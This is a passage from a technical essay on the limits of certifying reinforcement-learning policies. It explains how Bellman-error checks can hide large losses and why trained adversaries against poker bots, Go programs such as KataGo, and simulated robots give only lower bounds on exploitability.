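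A policy can lose almost twice as much. For example, the looping state could have a second action, with no immediate reward, that leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.199 at every step forever. That second state is worth 19.9, but if its estimate is 9.9, the right-hand side there is 0.199 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10, so the error is again 0.1. The estimated values are 9.9 for looping and 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.8 for leaving, so the greedy policy loops forever and collects no reward. Leaving would have earned 19.7, so the loss is close to the bound of 20.

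To guarantee a gap of at most 1, a checker must show that the Bellman error in every state is at most 0.05 when γ = 0.9, 0.005 when γ = 0.99, and 0.0005 when γ = 0.999.

Dividing the error by the size of the estimates doesn't help. In the looping state this relative error is always 1 − γ, however wrong the estimate is, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) reports this pattern in trained agents, whose relative error fell at high discount factors while their returns got worse. The absolute error was the more reliable warning.

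### What an average leaves out

In the two-state example (γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 per step for staying in A and 2 per step in B), suppose the value estimates are 10 for A and 0 for B. The estimated value of staying in A is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which matches the estimate for A, so the Bellman error in A is exactly zero. The greedy policy is to stay in A, but its true gap is 8.

The error in B is 2, but a checker who collects data by running "stay" never sees B. Even if one sample in a thousand came from B, the average error would be only 0.002. Using that average as e would give a bound of 0.04, but the true gap is 200 times as large. The correct e is 2, which gives a valid but loose bound of 40, five times the true gap.

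In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) prove a bound of the same form from the sum of squared errors over every state-action pair. The square root of that sum is never smaller than the largest single error, so the bound remains valid. The root-mean-square error, however, can be much smaller than the largest error. Over a million pairs, it can be 0.001 even when one pair has an error of 1.

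### Errors that cancel

The general warning against this proxy comes from two papers, one on the accuracy of value estimates and an earlier one on the quality of policies. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the Bellman error shows how far an estimate is from a fixed policy's true value. A checker needs that value to calculate the gap, and an overestimate makes the gap look smaller than it is.

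They rewrite the Bellman error in terms of the value error, which is the estimate minus the true value:

Bellman error now = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

If both value errors have the same sign, they mostly cancel. With γ = 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 1 have a Bellman error of 0.01. Estimates that are randomly too high or too low by 1 are equally inaccurate, but their average absolute Bellman error is 1. Estimates that are all too high by 100 also have a Bellman error of 1, so the measure can't distinguish them from estimates that are randomly off by 1.

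Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if the average absolute Bellman error is 1 over the states and actions the policy visits, the average value error lies between about 0.5 and 100. They also show that, of two value functions, the one with the larger value error can have the smaller Bellman error everywhere. So even with unlimited data, comparing the Bellman errors of two functions doesn't show which is more accurate.

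When data are missing, a wrong value estimate can have zero Bellman error on the data that remain. Suppose every reward is 0 and the data contain one transition, from a first state to a second. Both true values are 0, but an estimate of C for the first state and C ÷ γ for the second satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on the data, for any C. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data omit a state-action pair that the policy may reach from the pairs they include. No other measure computed from such data can rule out every false solution.

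*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a case with two states and two actions, in which the agent decides when to replace an engine. The data omit one of the four state-action pairs, and the estimate for that pair is 10 too high. The other three estimates then satisfy their Bellman equations to within rounding but are off by 7.4 to 9.

### The experiments on simulated robots

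Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these failures occur in practice, using five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulator is deterministic, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They found true values by resetting the simulator to a given state, taking a given action, and running the policy, a fully trained controller, for 1,000 steps. Each data set held a million transitions from either the controller or a noisy version of it. At the highest noise level, 0.5, the noisy version acted at random half the time and otherwise perturbed the controller's action.

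They compared two methods of fitting values. Direct minimization adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation to make the Bellman error small. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the left side and treats the right side as a slowly changing target. The table gives the results at the highest noise level, with the Bellman error as a mean of squares and the value error as a percentage of the controller's average true value.

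| Robot | Bellman error, direct minimization | Value error, direct minimization | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 63% | 170 | 22% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 43% | 35 | 21% |
| Ant | 0.35 | 56% | 343 | 30% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

Fitted Q-evaluation had a larger Bellman error than direct minimization but a smaller value error on every noisy data set. Some fitted Q-evaluation runs diverged at two lower noise levels on HalfCheetah, and the published averages exclude them. On Humanoid, direct minimization's Bellman error fell from 1.11 on the controller's own data to 0.07 at the highest noise level, while its value error rose from 6% to 63%.

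A second experiment removed the problem of missing data by fitting values to one complete run of 1,000 steps. It added a third method, Monte Carlo, which fits the total reward observed after each step. On HalfCheetah, the average absolute Bellman errors were 0.41 for direct minimization, 0.76 for fitted Q-evaluation and 2.76 for Monte Carlo. The value errors were in the opposite order, at 23.4, 8.9 and 2.8. Across the five robots, the ratio of value error to Bellman error ran from 0.7 to 77, most of the range that the theory allows. On Ant and Humanoid, however, Monte Carlo had the smallest error of both kinds.

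The Bellman error was still informative in one setting. For value functions fitted by direct minimization and tested on the controller's own data, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99. When the test data came from a slightly noisy controller, the correlation was negative for all five robots, between −0.46 and −0.83. A developer who uses one training method and measures the error on states the policy itself visits can therefore learn something from watching it fall, but a checker who receives a value function from an unknown source can't rely on the same pattern.

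These experiments measured the accuracy of the values, not the quality of the policy. Adding 100 to every optimal value makes the estimates badly wrong without changing which action looks best, so the greedy policy is still optimal. Conversely, *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (posted in 2025 but apparently much older) describes a backgammon program whose value error fell by half while its play kept getting worse. A choice between two moves depends on the difference between their values, which can have the wrong sign even when both estimates are close to the true values.

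### The gain from changing one action

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, studied policies directly. They begin with the policy's true value V^π and calculate how much the agent would gain in each state by changing one action and then following the policy as before:

gain(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V^π(s′) ] − V^π(s)

The gain is never negative, and a policy is optimal if its gain is zero in every state. The false solutions in the previous paragraphs can't arise because V^π is the policy's true value, not an estimate. In the two-state example, the true value of B is 20, so the gain in A for "stay" is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. A checker who knew the value of B would reject the policy after testing only A.

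A policy that needs two changes can still go undetected. Suppose a middle state M lies between A and B, so that "go" leads from A to M with no reward. In M, the agent can return to A or continue to B, again with no reward, and the tested policy returns. The policy's value is 10 in A and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in M. Going from A to M and then following the policy would earn only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the gain from changing only the action in A is zero. In M, continuing to B would earn 18 instead of 9. An agent that made both changes would earn 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2 from A, so the true gap is 6.2. The tested policy never visits M, so a checker who watches it run sees no gain.

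The bound that Geist and colleagues prove includes a factor for this risk:

gap ≤ [ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) ] × C × average gain over the sampled states

To derive it, they follow the best policy but value each state by V^π. The total improvement over π is the discounted sum of what the best policy's action gains or loses at each step. No step can contribute more than gain(s), and the discounted visits add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ). But the checker averages the gain over a sample with a different mix of states. C corrects for this difference. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of the best policy's share of visits to the sample's share.

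If the sample contains only A, C is infinite, because the best policy also visits M and B. Suppose instead that 98% of the sample comes from A and 1% each from M and B. The average gain is then 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The best policy makes 81% of its discounted visits to B, so C is 0.81 / 0.01 = 81 and the bound is 10 × 81 × 0.09 = 72.9. The sample now includes A, M and B, but so little of it comes from M and B that the bound is far above the true gap of 6.2, and the certificate is of little use.

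Geist and colleagues tested the gain as a training target in 100 random environments, each with 30 states and four actions, using γ = 0.99. One program adjusted a policy to raise its average value, and another adjusted it to lower the average gain. Both used exact gradients, so sampling noise didn't affect the results. When both trained on a uniform mix of states, lowering the gain reduced the distance from the optimum, but raising the value directly reduced it more. The direct method often increased the gain while improving the policy, so a large average gain doesn't prove that a policy is poor.

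They then varied the mix of training states so that C ran from 1 to 25. The direct method did equally well at every value of C. The gain method matched it only at C = 1, where the training states have the same mix as the states the best policy visits. Its results worsened as C grew, until it no longer improved on its starting policy. Geist and colleagues conclude that the residual is generally a bad proxy for optimizing a policy. Their conclusion is about training. The bound still holds for any policy if the checker knows the gain and C, but C is hard to know because it depends on which states an unknown best policy would visit.

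Matching the best policy's visits also isn't enough when the checker has only estimated values. The economics survey repeated the comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues in a model of saving and investment with 4,795 state-action pairs. The 2,000 recorded transitions came from the optimal policy but covered only 11 of those pairs. Over ten runs, direct minimization reached a Bellman error about 1,500 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation did. Yet the average value errors, 7.38 and 7.31, were statistically indistinguishable, and the greedy policies chose the optimal action in only 6 to 8% of states. The data contained only the optimal policy's actions, so they didn't constrain the value estimates for other actions.

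### When the next state is random

In a random environment, the Bellman equation averages over possible next states, but a recorded transition includes only one of them. The average squared error over recorded transitions can therefore be lower for the wrong function than for the right one. Fujimoto and colleagues did not face this further difficulty because their MuJoCo environments were deterministic.

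For example, suppose a start state leads with equal probability to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to Y, which gives −1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 10 for X, −10 for Y and 0 for the start. Each sampled transition from the start compares 0 with either 9 or −9, so the true values have a squared error of 81 there and zero at X and Y. If a checker samples the three states equally, the average error of the true values is 27. A function that assigns 0 to every state has an error of 0 at the start and 1 at each of X and Y, for an average of about 0.67. The false function therefore has a much lower error than the true values, even though the sample covers every state.

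The standard remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same starting point, which usually requires a simulator. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid the second draw. They multiply the signed error on each transition by a weight that depends on the state and action, then average the products before taking the size, so that the random part cancels out. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that genuine errors of opposite sign can cancel too. The weights therefore have to be chosen so that the errors that matter still show up in the average.

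The tournament scores each candidate value function by using its difference from each rival in turn as the weight, subtracting a penalty, and keeping the largest score. It selects the candidate for which that score is smallest. If one rival is close to the true value function, the difference from it is close to the candidate's own value error, which is the ideal weight for exposing that error. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the selected candidate is nearly as accurate as the best one, under a technical condition on the environment and the data. They can drop the condition by reweighting the data to match the policy's visits, but then they must estimate the weights and the data must cover those visits. The guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so if every candidate is poor, the selected one is too. A checker with a single value function has no rivals to compare it with.

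Van der Laan (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a weaker test of a single value function. The test groups states with similar predicted values and compares each group's prediction with the average right-hand side of the Bellman equation for that group. The checker can also use the result to correct the predictions. A function can still pass if errors within a group cancel out, and van der Laan notes that poor data coverage limits how much the correction helps.

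When an agent sees only some features of the state, the Bellman error can be impossible to determine from any amount of data. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites a proof by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that two environments can produce identical observations and rewards even though the same value function has a different Bellman error in each. The paper defines a related quantity, the Bellman risk, and shows that observations do determine it.

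### What the remedies cost

Checking every state restores the guarantee but requires a list of the states or a proof that covers whole regions of them. The calculation has another advantage in small problems, where each state and action can have its own estimate. Lee and Yang show that minimizing the total squared error then has no false stopping points, so a method that converges has found the optimal values. When a formula with fewer parameters represents the values, that result no longer holds, but the bound still does.

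Using the largest Bellman error instead of the average removes the problem of rare states. It doesn't remove the factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), and it requires a proof that no state has a larger error than the one reported. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest error overall, so a checker who searches for bad states and finds none still doesn't know how far apart the two are.

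Better data can make C smaller. Geist and colleagues suggest spreading the sample over many states when the task has only one starting point. With a uniform sample, C can't exceed the number of states, a limit that is useful for 30 states but not for 10¹²⁰. In medicine or education, collecting such data may also mean trying bad actions on real people. Jiang and Xie (2025) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that even when a family of functions contains the right values, learning them from recorded data often requires further assumptions about the family or the data.

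The checker can avoid the Bellman equation by running the policy many times and averaging its total reward. Errors in a value function then have no effect, and only sampling error remains. If running the policy is too dangerous, the checker can use recorded runs of another policy, weighting each run by how much more likely the tested policy was to take the same actions. Jiang and Xie show that the number of recorded runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of a run. If the other policy chose at random between two actions and the tested policy always picks one, each matching step doubles the weight. After 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches throughout, and it gets a weight of about a million.

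Direct measurement also gives only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the gap. As Geist and colleagues observe about maximizing the average value, a return of α proves that the gap is at most the optimal value minus α, but the optimal value is unknown. Without an upper bound on that value, the checker can only look for a policy with a higher return.

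## Trained opponents as substitutes for the best response

A checker who can't calculate a best response can still look for an opponent that beats the policy under test. The opponent may be a rival program, a simple hand-written strategy, or an attacker (a program built or trained to beat this one policy). Its average winnings above the value of the game give only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, and it is hard to know how far that bound is below the true value. Researchers have measured the gap in small games and with deliberately weak policies, and it ranges from almost nothing to the policy's entire exploitability.

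### Match results

A rival program is the easiest opponent to obtain because it already exists, but even a near-perfect rival may win little from a badly flawed policy. Timbers and colleagues showed this in Leduc hold'em, which is small enough for exact calculation. They trained an agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. They matched it against a player produced by CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium through repeated play against itself. The CFR+ player had an exploitability of about 0.00001, yet it won only 0.72 a game from the A2C agent. The agent's NashConv, the sum of a best responder's winnings in the two seats, was 4.78. A best responder would therefore have won 2.39 a game on average, more than three times as much as the CFR+ player.

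Nothing in the match result indicated that the A2C agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who chooses every action at random, whose NashConv is 4.74. In Liar's Dice, the same two methods produced a match result of 0.655 a game, while a best responder would have won 0.79. The match therefore revealed over 80% of the weakness in Liar's Dice, compared with 30% in the other game. A checker with only the match results could not have known which match revealed more.

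Near-equilibrium players win so little because they don't adapt. They play a strategy that no opponent can beat, and they gain only from mistakes that lower the opponent's score against that strategy. The extreme case is the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors, which wins nothing on average against any opponent.

Close matches between strong programs are also poor evidence that either program is close to optimal. In every match among the top three no-limit programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner gained less than 24 milliblinds a hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, ran a simple attacker against two of the three, and it won more than 3,000 milliblinds a hand from each.

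### Local best response

Their attacker, called local best response, looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will then check or call until the end of the hand. It needs to know how the tested policy would act with every hand it might hold. On each turn it works as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the tested policy could have. After every action by the tested policy, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the policy would take that action with that hand, and rescales the results to add up to one.
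2. It deals out all possible remaining shared cards and works out how often its own hand would win.
3. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the tested policy would fold, and how strong the remaining hands would be if the policy stayed in.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and the attacker would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 chips. If the attacker bet 100, the tested policy would fold half the time and call with its stronger hands. Against those hands, the attacker wins only 30% of the time, gaining 200 chips with a win and losing 100 with a loss. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips, so the attacker bets.

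Even if these assumptions are crude, the attacker still plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the best response would, and a wrong assumption can only lower the bound.

Local best response can win far less than the best response, as Lisý and Bowling found with a player who calls every bet. The best response to this player is to wait until all the cards have been dealt, then bet everything if the hand is more likely to win than lose. This strategy bets half the time and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average gain of a quarter of a stack, or 50 big blinds when each player starts with 200. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and later cards sometimes lowered that chance. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49. When they allowed it only to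 fold or call, it won nothing.

The same sensitivity appeared against competition programs. One was Slumbot, from which Fan and Farina's program later won 33 milliblinds a hand. The 2016 version of Slumbot lost about 4,020 milliblinds a hand to an attacker that acted only in the last two betting rounds and had four options (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, bet everything). An attacker that could use 56 bet sizes from the start of the hand won only 763. A true best response can't do worse when it has more options, but a greedy attacker can, because it has more ways to bet too early.

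With its most effective settings, local best response won at least 3,302 milliblinds a hand from each of the four competition programs in the study, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750. Act1 lost the least to local best response but had lost to Slumbot in the competition, so the two programs ranked differently under the two tests.

One other program, which distinguished every possible hand but allowed for only the same four options as the simpler attacker, had no such losses at first. When Lisý and Bowling restricted the attacker to those options too, the attacker lost 536 milliblinds a hand, although a full best response within the same limits would have won 90. When the attacker used other bet sizes in the last two rounds, which the program could handle only by treating them as one of its own, the attacker won 2,403. A checker who took the attacker's initial loss as a sign of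 safety would have missed both weaknesses.

### Learning the attacker

Local best response depends on a rule about poker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes local best response as one case of a general recipe, in which the checker fixes the tested policy and uses any single-agent method to look for the best policy against it. Timbers and colleagues follow this recipe with approximate best response, which learns its own rule and so can work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

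1. At its turn, the attacker calculates the probability of each hidden state, such as each hand the tested policy might hold, from that policy's earlier actions.
2. It draws one hidden state from these probabilities and simulates the rest of the game. Its own simulated moves favour actions that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations, and the tested policy supplies the replies.
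3. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the attacker records the result. If the simulation stops sooner, the attacker records the network's estimate.
4. It stores the average result for each information state, so it can't use hidden cards when it chooses a move.
5. After several hundred simulations (800 in the card and dice games), it chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.
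6. After the game, a training program adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final result. The better network then guides the next searches.

Because the attacker plays legally, its result is again a lower bound on the best response's value, but it is again not guaranteed to find the best response. The method's first step also needs a complete list of hidden states, which is easy to make for 1,326 poker hands but impossible in games where the hidden information has too many combinations.

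In small games, calculating the best response exactly is much faster than learning it. In Leduc hold'em, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the learned attacker took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. Timbers and colleagues recommend the exact calculation wherever it is feasible, and ran their method on small games to see how close it came to the exact result.

### How much each attacker found

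The table compares the attackers' winnings with those of the true best response. The best-response figures are NashConv values, which add up both seats, and the Texas hold'em figures are in big blinds.

| Game | Tested policy | True best response | Found by learned attacker | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | A2C agent | 4.78 | 93% | Not tested |
| Leduc hold'em | Random | 4.74 | 86% | Not tested |
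| Liar's Dice | A2C agent | 1.58 | 97% | Not tested |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 94% | Not tested |
| Texas hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |
| Texas hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |

(The paper's text calls the last game no-limit and its table calls it limit, so these figures aren't comparable with the no-limit results above.)

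Local best response does well against the player who always calls because that player behaves exactly as the method assumes. Against a random player, the most profitable plan takes several moves, and local best response plans only one. The learned attacker can find such plans, but it failed to win almost a third of what it could have won from the player who always calls, even though the best response to that player can be stated in one sentence.

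Neither attacker is better in general, but the better of their two results is about 99% or more for each of the three hold'em players, which is a good reason to run both. A checker who had calibrated an attacker on only the random player or only the caller would have been badly wrong about its results on the other.

All these policies are weak, and an attacker that can beat weak policies may find no way to beat a stronger one. This happened in chess when Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, and attacked it at several stages of training. The attacker learned to beat the policy from 50,000 training batches but not the one from 100,000 batches or any later one, and repeated runs gave similar results.

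Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing learning signal. The attacker began with a random network and never won, so it had no successful games to learn from. The chess program was far from perfect and couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at any setting above level 5, so search error explains the attacker's failure much better than the absence of a weakness does. The attacker had trouble finishing games even against a player who moved at random, and drew about 10% of them. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the attacker on ordinary games between strong agents, so that it can play reasonably well before it looks for weaknesses.

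Only the comparison with Stockfish shows that the chess policy did not become unexploitable during training. Without that comparison, a checker would see the attacker's success fall from high to zero as the policy improved, as it would if the policy had become unexploitable.

In Go, the same method succeeded against a much stronger program, whose network alone won every game against two established Go programs. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, ending the game, and the attacker won under the scoring rules. Until then, the tested program had predicted a win with high confidence. Human players would have removed the stones that couldn't survive and counted a win for the tested program. Many computer versions of Go leave those stones on the board, so the lower bound was valid for the game as programmed, though not necessarily for Go as people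 play it. Timbers and colleagues guess that the program had seen such positions only at the start of its training and had forgotten how they end.

More search made the tested program harder to exploit, but it could still be exploited. In one example, extra search lowered the program's estimate of its chances after passing to 0.23, but it passed anyway because it had already run so many simulations of that move.

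### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The scoring flaw left open whether an attacker could beat a very strong Go program in a way that human players would recognize as a loss. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the attackers took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman. The attackers lose to human amateurs. Their main strategy also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could copy it.

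In this cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a smaller group of the attacker's stones. KataGo misjudges the ring's safety, and the attacker captures it. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid the danger.

Developers can try to train away a known weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences and trained new attackers against each. In one defence, KataGo's developers had added cyclic positions to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but further training against it raised that attacker's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.

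A second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer that they trained from scratch. The table shows how often new attackers won. With more visits, the defending program searches more before each move, and the standard KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

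| Defending program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
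| After nine rounds | New attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The exchange would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. Tseng and colleagues found this attack, which does not involve rings, by starting the attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. An attacker trained onward from the successful cyclic version might well have kept trying to form rings.

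These attackers also had an easier start than the one in chess. The original attacker first learned to beat KataGo at a single visit per move, so it had wins to learn from before it played the full program. This may explain why it succeeded where the chess attacker stalled, though the two projects differ in many other ways.

The nine-round experiment gives the clearest evidence that a failed attack can mislead a checker. After each round, the defended program beat the earlier attackers and usually won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the programs they were trained to exploit, so a checker who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the defence had worked. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat the programs from all three rounds, even when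 those programs searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had become stuck in local minima, where no small change to the attacker improved its results.

A plateau in training is also weak evidence that the attacker has reached its limit. The new attacker in the table stopped improving after 1,401 days of computing time on a single graphics processor, with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker won 42% against the same program even when the program searched 16 times as much, so treating 4% as the limit would have understated the achievable win rate by about a factor of ten.

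The defences made it harder for attackers to win, particularly when the program searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack took few resources. It remained difficult to resist an attacker that could keep training after the defence was finished. A checker can therefore use a library of old attacks to test whether the developer has fixed known weaknesses, but will learn little from it about new ones.

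### Evenly matched agents under attack

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) directly compares match results with a trained attacker's results in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The players can't see each other's cards, and play starts with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states, far too many for the attacker of Timbers and colleagues to list. The champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin's program samples some of the possible hidden states and searches for a plan that does well across them.

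The two programs were closely matched, with Rubin's searching program winning 50.5% of games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each program, starting from an existing policy and using the same protocol for 250 rounds. But the attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while the one trained against Rubin's program won 61.9%.

The match and the attack tested slightly different versions of the searching program. In the match, it sampled 64 hidden states without knowing the opponent's deck, while under attack it sampled 16 and knew the deck. Another version that sampled 64 states and knew the deck lost 69.3% of games to its attacker, a difference of 21 points from ByteRL. Rubin ran only one attack on each version, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 61.9% and 69.3% is due to chance.

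The larger difference from ByteRL is unlikely to be chance alone, because Rubin's 90.1% closely reproduced the 90.4% of an earlier published attack. The difference may mean that the searching program has fewer weaknesses, or that its weaknesses are harder for this kind of attacker to learn to use. The attack on ByteRL is strong evidence that ByteRL is exploitable. The weaker result against the searching program gives a smaller lower bound on exploitability, but two lower bounds don't establish which program is more exploitable.

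Rubin also tested a version under official competition conditions, without knowledge of the opponent's deck, and it beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games. Rubin expects this version to be more exploitable than the ones in the experiment. No one attacked it, so any claim about resistance to attack applies only to the configurations that the attacker faced.

### Hundreds of attackers

A checker can train many attackers with different settings in case one gets stuck. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) did this for simulated robots in MuJoCo. Their attackers change the sensor readings that reach the robot's controller, within a fixed limit, to minimize its reward. The mathematics is the same as for an opponent in a game, because the attacker gains exactly what the controller loses.

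In one study, researchers trained controllers with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of one method, which differed only in their training settings. The most damaging 5% of settings, about 22 of the 432, overlapped little from one defence to another. Settings that produced a strong attacker against one defence often produced a weak one against another, so a developer who reuses the settings from an earlier study may get a reassuring result only because the attacker is weak.

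The measured loss also depended on the attack method. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, one controller scored about 5,781 without an attacker. The most damaging of 600 attackers from one method reduced this to 4,701. Another method reduced it to 3,737, and a third, with 432 attackers, to 1,624. Scores varied considerably between episodes, but a checker using only the first method would have reported a loss of less than a fifth when another attacker could cause a loss of more than two-thirds.

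Averaging results over many attackers can also make a policy look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues compared five controllers and found that the one with the best mean and median scores collapsed against some attackers. Another controller had lower averages but did not collapse against any of them. Exploitability depends on the worst opponent, so a checker should not average a strong attacker's result with those of weaker ones. Andam and colleagues also report the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. This average is useful for comparing controllers when an extreme attack is unlikely, but it gives a weaker lower bound on exploitability than the worst result does.

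An attack test can also overstate exploitability if the checker reports the strongest of many attackers, because each attacker's measured strength is an estimate. Suppose 432 attackers are equally strong and the checker measures each with the same sampling error. By chance alone, the one with the highest result will usually appear about three standard errors stronger than it is. The checker can avoid this by selecting the strongest attacker from one set of games and measuring it again on a new set.

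Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per controller, compared with their estimate of between 30 and about 200 in earlier studies. Evaluating the six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment. They tried to reduce this work by choosing attacker settings at random. As the number of random choices rose to 56, the attackers came closer to the strongest one from the full grid, but none beat it. The full grid was also a finite list chosen by the researchers, and settings outside it may produce even stronger attackers.

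### What a failed attack supports

A failed attack shows only that a particular search method with a particular budget found no opponent that won more than a stated amount. This can still be useful to a developer who cares how much effort an attack takes as well as whether one exists. Tseng and colleagues treat the computing power needed to train a winning attacker as a measure of robustness. By this measure, a program that takes a year of training to beat is more robust than one that takes a day, even if both have the same exploitability. However, the measure can change quickly when someone invents a better method or publishes an attack that others can copy.

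The claim is more informative if the checker first tests the attacker on policies with known weaknesses, preferably ones similar to the policy under test. An attacker may win 99% of the possible amount against a random poker player but only a small fraction of the possible amount against a trained one. Similarly, beating a chess program early in its training did not predict success against later versions. The original KataGo was a better target for checking attacks on its defended versions, because it was similarly strong and had a weakness that researchers already knew an attacker could learn to exploit.

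A checker learns more from trying several algorithms and starting points than from repeating one setup. The repeated chess runs all failed in the same way, and a checker could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation. Repeating a run with new random seeds helps when chance decides whether an attacker gets stuck, but not when every run lacks something the attacker needs, such as a first win to learn from or an option to bet the right amount.

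Giving the attacker more access to the policy can also help, and it is fair because the definition of exploitability already allows the opponent to know the policy completely. Local best response, for example, needs the policy's probabilities for each possible hand. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but they couldn't read its weights or directly calculate how a change in the position would change its output. Attackers with that information might have done better or needed less compute. But the attacker must not see the other player's cards or know the outcome of a random choice in advance, because its winnings would then no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

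The report should also state the budget, including the training length, network size and amount of search on both sides. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) give most of these details for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits. They trained a separate attacker for each seat, with a million steps of play each, and state that the results are a lower bound. In the three-player game, the attackers' average winnings fell from about 1 a round against an early version of the agent to about 0.25 against later ones, where 2 is the most a player could win. An attacker whose network had layers four times as wide won no more. This makes it less likely that network size limited the attacker, but both attackers used the same learning method and could have missed the same weaknesses in the agent.

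Outside zero-sum games, a checker must also choose the attacker's goal carefully. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, consider cooperative games, where the players share a reward. An attacker that only tries to lower its partner's reward can refuse to cooperate. The reward is then low with any partner, however good, so the test does not expose a particular policy's flaws. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the attacker's behaviour to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the policy under test.

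Each of these steps can raise the lower bound or make a low one more credible. Correcting the attacker's result by its success rate on known policies is unreliable, because a new policy may fall outside the range seen before. If an attacker found between 69% and 100% of the true figure in earlier tests and now wins 1 a game, the correction would put the true figure between 1 and about 1.45, but only if the new policy falls within that range. The correction also cannot fix a result with the wrong sign, since dividing a loss by a success rate still gives a loss. Local best response found 99% of what it could win from the player who always calls, but it lost 536 milliblinds a hand to a program from which a best response under the same limits would have won 90.

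## Bounding every response without enumerating them

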